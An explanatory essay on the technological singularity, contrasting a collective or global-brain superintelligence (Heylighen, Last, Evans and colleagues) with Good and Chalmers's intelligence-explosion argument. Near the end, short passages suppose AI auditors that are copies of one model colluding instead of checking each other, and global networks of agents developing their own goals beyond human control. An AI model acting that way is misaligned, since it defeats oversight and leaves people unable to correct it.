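# The singularity as collective superintelligence: the claim, its rival and its critics

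## What "singularity" means, and what a collective one would be

The technological singularity is a predicted transition after which technological and social change would be too fast or too strange for present models to describe. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, define it as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization. People who use the word agree on about that much, but disagree about what would cause it. AI researchers usually mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. A less familiar view is that the singularity would come from society itself, as people and computers become so closely connected that together they work as a single superintelligence, perhaps with experiences of its own.

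### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word comes from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician, who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways they were used to. The remark is a single sentence in a paper mostly about mathematics. Ulam does not say which of them used the phrase, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Just before it, he describes von Neumann's worry that people may stop caring about abstract science.

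Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the word its present sense in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Ulam's sentence and then parted company with it. Von Neumann, he thought, still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge the essence was the creation of minds greater than human, an event he would be surprised to see before 2005 or after 2030, and he took the runaway that follows from I. J. Good's argument of 1965 that a machine cleverer than its designers would design better machines still. He saw several ways to get there:

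- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhumanly intelligent entity;
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The idea of a collective singularity descends from Vinge's network route. He grouped this route with human-computer interfaces under "intelligence amplification" and guessed that amplification would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He wanted researchers to use office networks to make teams more effective than their individual members, and to think of such a team as a "combination organism". He thought the worldwide Internet was progressing fastest of all the projects he listed and might bring about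 the singularity first.

His evidence was modest. He reckoned that the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without the advice administrators got from USENET, the discussion network of the day. This suggests that pooled advice is useful, but not that a network could wake up.

Vinge later dropped his 1993 requirement that the network wake up. His 2008 list, as Gizmodo summarised it, has an "Internet Scenario", in which humanity with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being, and a "Digital Gaia" scenario, in which a network of embedded microprocessors does the same. Both scenarios require only that the system perform well enough, which an observer could check without settling anything about consciousness.

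### What the word has come to mean

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and advocate of the intelligence explosion, complained that people were combining separate theses under the name "singularity". He distinguished three theses and gave each a modest core and a strong form.

Accelerating change is the thesis most people have met, often through the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past understates how much change is coming. The strong form adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was close to this sense in July 2026 when he said that "we are now in the singularity" and also described a continuous exponential with no single tipping point.

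The second thesis, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, is about a limit to prediction. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress until now, and a future made by better minds would differ in kind. The strong form holds that nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do, because knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue will move would require playing as well as Deep Blue. But a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict quite safely who will win. Vinge came close to the strong form in a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, when he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In later replies to critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, he kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable but admitted he had no decisive argument for it. He settled for the milder claim that progress in their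 world would be less knowable than progress has been so far.

Another meaning of "singularity" is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can improve intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. Yudkowsky's strong version compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. The process runs away if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and dies out if it triggers fewer.

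The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong ones conflict. Suppose someone predicts the state of the world in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They deny the limit to prediction, and they assume that much cleverer engineers would work no faster than the old ones, which believers in an intelligence explosion reject. So evidence for steady trends is not necessarily evidence for an intelligence explosion.

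The collective version doesn't quite match any of these. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term. He found the same three main groups, but separately listed "phase transition", a shift to a new form of organisation. He placed the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin and the systems theorist Francis Heylighen under this entry.

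The mechanism is what Turchin called a metasystem transition, in which separate systems join under some shared control that at first does little more than coordinate them. They keep their differences, specialise, and end up depending on the whole, much as free-living cells did when they formed bodies. If humans joined in the same way, humanity would become a superorganism. Sandberg cautions that the model is largely qualitative, and that the transition is undefined without a detailed account of how the parts behave. The model therefore gives no speed or date for the transition. A superorganism would also have to involve a large part of the species, whereas an intelligence explosion could in principle begin in one laboratory.

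### Faster, better or more numerous

"Superintelligence" needs the same care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, divided it into three forms.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a software copy of a brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon (quoted in the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*).

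A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals. Vinge distinguished speed from intelligence in 1993 by asking whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would produce even one human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

A collective superintelligence is a system of a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general fields. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, such a system is best at tasks that can be split into parts for its members to complete in parallel.

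The word "present" matters because humanity as a whole is, as Vinge (2005) put it in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If outperforming one person were enough, the collective singularity would have happened long ago. Bostrom sets the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century, so today's firms, markets and sciences fall short by definition, however much they outperform an individual, and the predicted singularity is a very large further jump.

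*Are corporations superintelligent* observes that corporations can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once because those jobs divide into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of employees can write an operating system in a minute, or play great chess at one second a move. Adding people does not produce the kind of speed or quality Bostrom has in mind.

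### A firm that thinks, decides and may feel nothing

People who call society a mind may be making any of several claims, and the example of an accounting firm is enough to distinguish them.

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to perform tasks. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists aggregation as one way groups can outperform individuals, since many people can often do cognitive work faster than one person can. A firm with five hundred accountants, for example, will finish more audits this year than its best accountant could in a career. In the strict sense, though, collective intelligence means doing a task better than the group's best member could alone. To show that, the firm would have to do something like catch a fraud its best accountant would have missed, rather than just complete many competent audits.

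A group agent, by contrast, is a group that outsiders can usefully treat as having beliefs and goals of its own. Suppose the three partners in a firm agree to open a Berlin office only if there is demand, staff are available and the rules allow it, and they vote on each condition separately. Anna doubts only the demand, Ben only the staffing and Carla only the rules. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the firm opens the office, even though each partner, deciding alone, would have said no. A competitor could therefore predict the firm's decisions better by studying its procedures than by asking the partners what they want.

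Collective awareness is the stronger claim that the group has experiences of its own, beyond those of its members. Nothing said so far gives us reason to think the firm has them. It may catch every fraud in Germany and pursue its Berlin policy for decades without experiencing anything. Even a single superhuman mind might be far more competent than a human without being more aware. In his replies to critics, Vinge imagined a creature whose self-aware part was no deeper than a human being, but whose vastly better "intuition" came from processes it was not conscious of.

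A collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires only superintelligent performance. If the group were also an agent, it would act with more purpose. In the most ambitious form of the prediction it would also be aware, and each of these claims needs its own argument.

### Growth that reaches infinity on paper

The remaining idea is mathematical. A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays fixed. If output doubles every 100 years, it is four times its starting size after two centuries and 1,024 times after ten. Output becomes enormous but is finite at every date, and no year is special because the percentage growth rate is always the same.

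Growth is hyperbolic when the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Let the first doubling take 100 years, the next 50, the next 25, and so on, halving each time. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into two centuries. A smooth curve with this property is size = 200 / (200 − t), where t is years elapsed and the starting size is 1.

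| Year | Doubling time fixed at 100 years | Doubling time halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 175 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 190 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 199 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 200 | 4 | no value: division by zero |

The two columns are hard to tell apart for the first century, which is one reason people can look at the same history and disagree about which curve it follows.

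Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in how strongly growth depends on what already exists. Sandberg gives a general form for the growth of knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ the amount added per year, g a constant, and φ (phi) the strength of the feedback. With φ = 1, doubling the stock doubles the yearly addition, and growth is exponential. The hyperbolic column above has φ = 2, so doubling the stock quadruples the addition. With any φ above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. For the same starting pace, that date is 200 years away with φ = 2 and 2,000 years away with φ = 1.1. A small disagreement about φ can therefore become a disagreement about whether there is a singularity at all.

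Nothing real becomes infinite in year 200; the infinity only marks where the formula fails. Before then, some factor the equation leaves out, such as land, energy or the time an experiment takes, must start to matter, and growth then follows a different rule. Vinge explained in his 2005 talk that he chose the word "singularity" for a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

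Some growth theorists go further and rule out any equation that yields infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg thinks this excludes too much, because a model can fit the present and near future well and still break down later. He quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret the point where an equation reaches infinity as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, like water boiling. That is a fair defence of studying the curves, but it leaves open what the new regime would be, since either a stall in growth or a superintelligence would count.

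It is not obvious that groups think better than individuals, rather than just getting more done, though experiments can help answer this. Whether a group could be aware is a question for the philosophy of mind, and measuring the group's performance will not answer it. Economists and historians disagree about whether runaway growth will happen or some scarce input will prevent it. Those who expect runaway growth disagree about whether anyone can predict when it will happen.

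## The case that society is becoming a superintelligence

The collective version of the singularity grew out of likening society to a living body, a comparison that long predates computers. For most of its history the comparison explained very little. In the 1990s a few researchers in Brussels tried to turn it into a theory of how a network of people and machines could begin to learn and think. In 2026 three authors at Google made a similar case centred on AI agents.

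### From the social organism to the global brain

Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, traces the comparison between a society and an organism back to Aristotle. Its leading Victorian advocate was the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who argued in his *Principles of Sociology* that a society, like an animal, becomes more complex as it grows, that its members come to depend more on one another, and that it outlives them. But Spencer thought the comparison failed for consciousness, which is concentrated in one small part of an animal's body but spread among all the members of a society, with no organ that feels for the rest.

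Teilhard de Chardin held that complexity and consciousness rise together in evolution. He believed a layer of thought and communication, the *noosphere*, was forming around the Earth, just as a layer of living things had formed earlier. As the noosphere thickened, people would find it harder to think or act except collectively, until humanity formed something like a single super-consciousness. He called the end of this convergence the Omega Point and identified it with God. His best evidence is that the human brain is both the most complex and the most conscious biological system, but this doesn't explain why linking billions of brains should produce a further experience on top of theirs.

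In his 1938 book World Brain, H. G. Wells made a more practical proposal, a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone could consult. He hoped shared knowledge would end conflict between peoples. Heylighen thinks Wikipedia comes close to the memory Wells had in mind but is still far from an active brain.

Valentin Turchin, who proposed the idea of the metasystem transition, predicted in 1977 that humans would join into a global "superbeing" by connecting their nervous systems directly. The biologist Gregory Stock thought ordinary technology was already joining people into a superorganism, which he called Metaman. In his 1993 book *Metaman*, he compared the spread of railways and telephone lines to the growth of arteries and nerves in an embryo.

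This leaves open how the change would happen. Peter Russell, who coined the phrase "global brain" in the early 1980s, and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that a brain has about ten billion neurons, that the world would soon have about ten billion people, and that large systems tend to reorganise themselves at a certain size. Heylighen is scathing about this argument. By the time he wrote, the accepted count of neurons was about a hundred billion, and even a perfect match would have been only a coarse analogy. The idea still needed an explanation of why selfish individuals would come to work as one system.

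### How traces replace instructions

In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) asks how useful it is to treat society as an organism, much as a competitor might treat the accounting firm in the previous section as an agent with its own policy on Berlin. His account does not depend on society literally being an organism. He claims that treating it as one becomes more useful as technology advances. For now, he compares humanity to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can live together or alone, and says that humans are much less committed to their society than ants are to their colony.

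The simplest part of his mechanism is stigmergy, or coordination through traces. One person's work leaves a mark in a shared place, and the mark prompts the next person's work. Suppose a Wikipedia reader corrects a wrong date in an article about a bridge. Another reader adds a photograph, and a third sees from it that the article gives the wrong number of arches. The three have never spoken, and no editor assigned their tasks. Each saw what to fix or add by reading the article, and the more it contains, the more there is to correct and extend.

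Stigmergy works especially well for knowledge because sharing a fact does not use it up. Someone who reads Wikipedia for years without editing it takes nothing from anyone, unlike a villager who eats shared grain but never plants any. This removes one of the main obstacles to large-scale cooperation, though only for goods that people can copy for free.

Economists explain large organisations partly by transaction costs, the trouble of finding a supplier, comparing prices, building trust and writing a contract. A hospital that had to do all this every morning for its cleaning would do better to employ its own cleaners. If communication becomes cheap and reliable, these costs fall, and the hospital can hire a cleaning firm instead. The firm serves many hospitals, is controlled by none of them, and has more reason than a hospital manager to care about better ways of cleaning floors.

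Heylighen generalises the example with two principles from cybernetics, the study of control and communication. Under W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the disturbances it must deal with. A manager who tried to direct every movement in a hospital would need to be as complex as the hospital, so managers have to delegate. Under Arvid Aulin's law of requisite hierarchy, the better the parts control themselves, the fewer layers of command they need. Easier communication therefore flattens hierarchies and turns some into networks of equals.

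He admits the same forces also push the other way. When distance stops protecting local producers, the largest firms can serve everyone, and he names computer operating systems as a field where a global monopoly might form. He expects outsourcing and new specialities to make up for the lost variety. The hospital shows that this can happen, but not how often. His argument for a general trend towards flatter organisation relies more on examples than on measurement.

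Easy movement is also dangerous, because diseases, panics and computer viruses travel through the same channels as medicine and news. A poor harvest in one country can put people out of work in a country three steps down the chain. In Heylighen's view, this pressure produces a brain. A society whose parts affect one another so quickly needs better ways to notice and respond to what is happening, just as animals with a circulation needed white blood cells to chase the microbes that travelled through it.

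### Four web pages that learn

So far the network only carries messages and stores work. In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) proposed a way for it to learn. They borrowed Hebb's rule from neuroscience, by which nerve cells that are active in close succession become more strongly connected. On the web, two pages that the same person reads one after the other correspond to two active cells.

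A companion paper, *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996), gives the numbers. Whenever someone follows a link, it gains 1 point. If they go from page A to B and then to C, a link from A to C gains 0.5, on the guess that A and C are related. Each step from A to B also adds 0.3 to the reverse link, from B to A.

A home-repair site might have four pages, called Damp walls, Condensation, Ventilation and Extractor fans. The site's author has linked each page to the next. Those three links start with a strength of 5, and the nine other possible links start at 0. A page displays a link only when its strength is 5 or more.

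Ten visitors click through the whole chain. The link from Damp walls to Condensation rises to 15. The link from Damp walls to Ventilation was hidden, so nobody has used it, but it now collects ten half-points and appears on the page. The next ten visitors take this shortcut and go on to Extractor fans. Their clicks create an even shorter route in the same way, and twenty more visitors then use it.

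| Link | Start | After 10 visitors follow the whole chain | After 10 more skip Condensation | After 20 more go straight to the fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp walls → Condensation | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Damp walls → Ventilation | 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Damp walls → Extractor fans | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Extractor fans → Damp walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The strongest link on the Damp walls page is now one that the page's author never made. The old link to Condensation has kept all its points, since the rule never subtracts any, but the new link has more. Each calculation looks at most two steps ahead, but shortcuts can build on earlier shortcuts, so pages any distance apart can become directly linked if enough people follow the path between them.

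Bollen and Heylighen tested the rule on a public website. They linked 150 of the most common English nouns at random and asked visitors to choose the word most closely associated with the one on the screen. Each page listed that word's ten strongest links. They ran the experiment twice, with more than 600 participants each time. "Mind" began with links to "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 4,200 choices across the whole network, its strongest links included "thought", "idea", "knowledge", "view" and "education". Groups of related words also formed, such as one for time and one for family and home, although the rule applies only to individual links.

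Visitors drifted towards a few popular clusters, so words outside them got little traffic and the network learned almost nothing about them. The second run added the reverse-link bonus, which gave visitors a way out of the clusters and made the results more even. The groups of words in the two runs overlapped by 76 per cent. This suggests that the random starting links did not determine the outcome, but Bollen and Heylighen warn that two runs are too few to be sure.

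This is good evidence that a network can absorb what its users collectively know without anybody organising it. It is weaker evidence of intelligence, because most English speakers could have written a decent list of associations for "mind" in a minute. Testing whether a group can beat its best member takes different experiments. The noun experiment also could not show what happens when the popular answer is wrong, because the popular word association is more or less the right one. If a wall is damp because of a leaking gutter, for example, an extractor fan will not dry it. The rule records that visitors clicked on fans, but not whether their walls dried out.

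### From learning to thinking

Once a network has useful links, a search program can follow them on a user's behalf using a method called spreading activation. The program gives some activation to the pages that match a query, passes part of it along their links in proportion to each link's strength, and adds up what arrives at each page. Heylighen reports that in an early prototype, the words "building", "work" and "paper" together brought up "office", which was not in the query.

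His favourite example is a dog that keeps licking a mirror. A keyword search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" fails if no one has written about that exact habit. With spreading activation, "dog" also activates "animal", "mirror" activates "glass" and "licking" activates "touching", so the search can find a page about animals that like to touch glass. This was an ambitious goal for a search engine in 1996. Language models now answer such questions routinely, but they learn to do so by training on text, not by strengthening links between pages.

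Heylighen and Bollen also wanted to make users part of the network. If the network detected a gap or contradiction in its stored knowledge, it could send a question to the person most likely to know the answer. With good enough interfaces, perhaps connected directly to the nerves, a thought could start in one person's mind, continue in the network, pass through another person's mind and return to the first much richer. They suggested that the web would then be a "brain of brains".

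### Who is in control?

Heylighen's last step is the transfer of control to a higher level that nobody directs, which he models on the market. No one decides the world price of copper, but miners use it to decide whether to dig, and manufacturers use it to decide whether to look for a substitute. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, which Heylighen compiled, a global brain would be controlled in much the same way, with goals that come from the wishes of everyone who uses it. Once it became intelligent enough to improve its own thinking, it would have passed through a metasystem transition, which the FAQ likens to Vinge's singularity.

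The claim that nobody is in charge has a practical problem. For pages on different servers to share link strengths, all the servers must follow a common standard, and Principia Cybernetica Web expects negotiations over it to raise many technical, economic and political difficulties. A company could avoid these negotiations by keeping every link and every click in one huge database. But then the company would choose the size of the bonuses and the threshold for showing a link, and the comparison with a market would no longer hold. The FAQ calls the central database a poor fit and probably a short-term solution, but it does not explain what would make a company give one up.

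A deeper problem is free riding, where some members benefit from cooperation without contributing. Metasystem transitions have been rare in evolution because each new unit needed some way to stop its members from cheating. Heylighen concludes that humanity does not yet count as a superorganism. He and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that shared culture could prevent cheating. People who talk to one another often tend to adopt the majority's rules and put pressure on anyone who breaks them. Groups with cooperative rules then outcompete groups without them, and the cooperating group grows as communication spreads.

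Selection between groups explains fairly well how villages became nations. It explains the final step less convincingly, because a global society would have no competitor. Heylighen has another mechanism, in which firms and institutions inside the network adapt to one another without any outside rival. That could keep suppliers efficient, but it is less clear that it would stop a powerful supplier from cheating everyone else.

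In 2007 Heylighen predicted that most of the developments he described would happen within ten to twenty years, including automatic delivery of goods through tunnels to people's basements and a web that learns new associations by itself. He expected the superorganism to be obvious to everyone within half a century. He added that one failed prediction should not count against the model, but that several would be reason enough to abandon it.

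### Last's distributed singularity

Heylighen treats global integration as almost inevitable. Cadell Last, who wrote his doctoral thesis in Brussels on the global brain, thinks half of that integration is not happening.

The P2P Foundation Wiki's *Global Brain Singularity* describes Last's thesis, published as a book in 2020, about a future "metasystem" in which civilisation reaches a qualitatively higher level of order. Last calls this a distributed singularity because the new intelligence would belong collectively to all the people and machines on the internet. It would let them solve planetary problems that today's governments cannot.

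*Global Commons in the Global Brain* (Last, 2016) makes the political argument. It proposes replacing both nation states and markets with networks run as a commons, a resource that its users manage together. The P2P Foundation Wiki's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain* reprints a long passage from it. Heylighen had divided globalisation into two processes, the growth of connections between people and the emergence of global institutions to regulate them. Last replies that the first goes ahead by itself, driven by corporations, but the second appears to be "totally non-existent", so people have to build the institutions deliberately.

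He sees two rival plans for doing so and dislikes both. He reads Kurzweil as telling people to wait while free markets produce godlike machines and then abundance for everyone. Last got the impression from Bostrom's United Nations talk on the dangers of machine learning that Bostrom wanted a small elite to develop advanced technology in secret and prevent others from developing it openly. Last instead proposes "distributed mechanisms (post-state) and open-access (post-capital)", meaning that many people would share decisions and anyone could use the results.

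Open access suits knowledge, for the reason that made Wikipedia work, but it does not settle who gets the electricity, land or computers. Heylighen's own warning that smoother channels also carry weapons and viruses applies to open access too. If a technology is dangerous in the wrong hands, giving it to everyone may be worse than giving it to a few, even if Last is right about the kind of government this worry tempts people to build. Last lists the design of new political collectives as an open question, including what form they should take and what rules would hold them together.

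### The version with AI agents

The older writers imagined computers mainly as a way to connect people. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, treat computers as members of the collective intelligence. The three, who all work with a research team at Google, think the idea of one gigantic mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

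Evans and colleagues argue mainly from history. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, not from better individual minds. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on discoveries they could not have made themselves. Then writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that could pursue a plan for longer than any official lived. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribes who did it did not understand its role in the economy. They see language models, which learn from accumulated human writing, as the next step.

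They also point to reasoning models, the AI systems that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Two of the three had earlier found, with other researchers, that such models carry on something like an internal debate, in which different perspectives question and check one another. How much this debate contributes is a question for experiments on groups and agents.

They then describe a society of mixed teams of humans and AI agents, which they call "centaurs". One person may direct many AI agents, or one AI may serve many people, and anyone may move in and out of several such teams in a day. An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine their answers, and each copy can do the same. The authors expect eight billion humans to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, in a system that would grow "like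 a city".

The first example weakens the historical argument. That example rests on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's hypothesis that primates in larger groups evolved larger brains, so a social cause improved the individual brain. In the later examples, individual brains stayed roughly the same because they could not change much in a few thousand years, whereas engineers can replace an AI model in months. The record therefore shows that organisation can produce great leaps when minds stay fixed. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when minds can also improve, so it does not justify "almost certainly".

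Evans and colleagues' proposal for keeping such a society safe is more convincing. The usual way to make a model behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge its answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Human institutions can work without everyone being good. A court, for example, has rules for the judge, lawyers and jury, and can function whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues want similar institutions that include both people and agents. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system for bias, while other systems would check the government's.

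However, assigning roles isn't enough to make a court work, because most judges must also refuse bribes and the two lawyers must be real opponents. If the auditor and the hiring system are copies of the same model, they may share blind spots, or cooperate when they are supposed to check each other. Institutions can make up for some bad members, but they probably can't replace the work of making members tolerably reliable.

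Researchers at Google DeepMind take the collective route seriously but don't commit to it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, so they too compare it with groups. They set out four routes to it from human-level AI: more scale, new kinds of AI, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. These routes can run at the same time.

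Figures from Genewein and colleagues show why the number of AI copies alone makes the collective route plausible. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make each unit of computation go about three times as far. These multiply to a little over 11, which the researchers round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, ten billion copies of an AI system could run for every one that could run at the start, which is more copies than there are people alive.

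They call this hypothetical. More advanced systems may each need far more computation, and companies may spend most of the increase on research. Ten billion copies of one system also fall short of Heylighen's idea, since he thinks a group's intelligence comes from members who see things differently. And if the collective were made only of AI agents, society itself would not be becoming a superintelligence, though it could have to live with something new.

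### Awareness and benevolence

In both the old and the new versions, intelligence lies in the exchanges between many different members, and the whole can do useful work that no member understands and needs no central planner. The versions differ on whether such a whole would be aware and whether it would be good for us.

Teilhard expected a super-consciousness, but Heylighen's account is far more modest. The FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web defines a feeling as a goal-seeking system's reaction to something that helps or hinders it, which is stronger when the event is unexpected. By that definition, a global brain has feelings when a new virus appears and millions of people start searching for news of it. The FAQ's other example is the grief after the death of Princess Diana. But individual people felt that grief, and the definition leaves open whether there was any beyond theirs. Evans and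 colleagues expect no "meta-mind", and their argument does not require the collective to feel anything.

Nearly all the early writers were hopeful that a collective superintelligence would be benevolent. Wells expected world peace, and Heylighen foresees more wealth, freedom and equality, with some stress and confusion on the way. Principia Cybernetica Web says that control "will always remain in human hands", because the network is made up of its users and would cease to exist if they stopped using it. Evans and colleagues call their vision neither utopian nor dystopian, and think a good outcome depends on building the right institutions.

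Schneider (2026) is more worried. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, she expects AI systems, their users and internet-connected devices to form one or more global brains that develop their own goals, with many humans reduced to nodes in the network. She treats controlling such systems as a distinct problem.

The promise of human control was reasonable when all the users were human, but it is much weaker if Evans and colleagues are right that most of the participating minds will soon be non-biological. Markets serve their buyers, so if agents buy, sell, search and click on a large scale, they will partly set the goals of the whole network. The network might then keep running even if people stopped using it.

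### Would it swallow the individual?

Many people dislike comparing society to a body because cells work for the body and are expendable. In a story about ancient Rome, the consul Menenius Agrippa calmed the rebellious plebeians by telling them that the hands should not rise up against the other organs. Marxists have seen such comparisons as a defence of the ruling class, and free-market liberals have seen them as a step towards Stalinism.

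Heylighen replies that a superorganism that suppressed its members would be stupid. By Ashby's law, a society can deal with more kinds of trouble if its members can respond in more ways. The Borg of *Star Trek*, who all think alike, would together be no more intelligent than one of them. Even ants do better when some wander off the trail, since a colony that only followed old paths would starve when the food at the end ran out. He also points out that Soviet planning was nothing like a living system, because orders went down from the top but very little information came back up about whether people had shoes.

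He uses the traffic code to answer the complaint that belonging to a larger system means obeying its rules. Drivers give up the choice of which side of the road to drive on, and in return they can travel almost anywhere safely. He thinks that global rules would mostly restrain dictators and monopolists, who have the most power to abuse, and that division of labour gives everyone else a wider choice of jobs.

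This is a good answer to the fear of a hive in which everyone is the same, but a weaker answer to the fear of being used. In the hospital example, the cleaning firm decides how to clean the rooms, but the hospital still decides which rooms and how clean, and the cleaner may have no more say than before. Heylighen's principles support letting people choose their means because that makes the system work better. They give no particular reason to let people choose their own ends when the system would work better if they didn't.

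His two main mechanisms also conflict. He relies on the majority to stop free riders by pressing the minority to accept its beliefs and morals, but he also relies on people who disagree to keep the society intelligent. The conflict might ease if people conformed only about the rules of cooperation, but a good deal of useful disagreement is about those rules. A society that is very good at silencing cheats may also silence people who want to reform the rules.

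Heylighen says nobody would have to join the global society. It could tolerate hermits and monasteries as long as they did no harm, though he doubts that many people would give up its medicine, comfort and company. Staying out would be harder for a whole country, since he expects countries outside to fall further and further behind. His example is the Cold War, in which the less successful bloc came under growing pressure to open up to the more successful one. If the integration he predicts were complete, however, people living under bad global rules would have no better-run society to compare theirs with or move to.

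## The case for an explosion in machine intelligence, and how it differs

In Heylighen's account, the web gets smarter because many people use it and leave traces for one another. An intelligence explosion would come from AI research instead. The statistician I. J. Good made the argument for one in a single paragraph in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out its premises in 2010. Economists have since turned the argument into a model whose main quantities AI companies could, in principle, measure.

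### From a better designer to an explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
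4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The fourth step is the doubtful one, although Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first three steps allow for a machine that beats every human designer but still needs ten years to produce a successor 2 per cent better than itself.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated the stages. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest human. "AI++" is as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His version has three premises and a conclusion, and each holds only if no "defeater" intervenes:

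1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument can succeed even if nothing dramatic happens for a hundred years.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war might do this, and so might a ban on building superintelligence. Chalmers doesn't count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be close to trivial. But *The Singularity: A Reply* lists limited resources among the defeaters. If AI progress stalled for lack of chips and electricity, Chalmers could consistently say that the argument was sound and a defeater had occurred, but the argument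 would not have helped anyone predict the stall.

Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation for the first premise. If the brain is a machine, a close enough simulation of it should behave as it does. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Our existence doesn't rule this out, because any creature intelligent enough to consider the question will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. Chalmers found the objection persuasive enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

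The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence but have no easy way to improve the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain more accurately would not help either, because a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

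Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the thesis is false, and a system 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker can build a successor only 5 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next gain is 2.5 per cent, and each later gain is half the one before. Intelligence then keeps rising, but never to more than about 21 per cent above the first maker's.

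The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains from one system to the next could shrink towards nothing. Chalmers answers that his argument rules this out by defining each new system as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. But defining such systems doesn't show that anyone can build them, and he agrees that this is the key issue. He is optimistic because small differences in design ability tend to make much larger differences to what the designer produces, and because it would be very surprising if evolution had come close to the best possible mind. He admits that he has no conclusive argument. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers's defence fails to rescue them.

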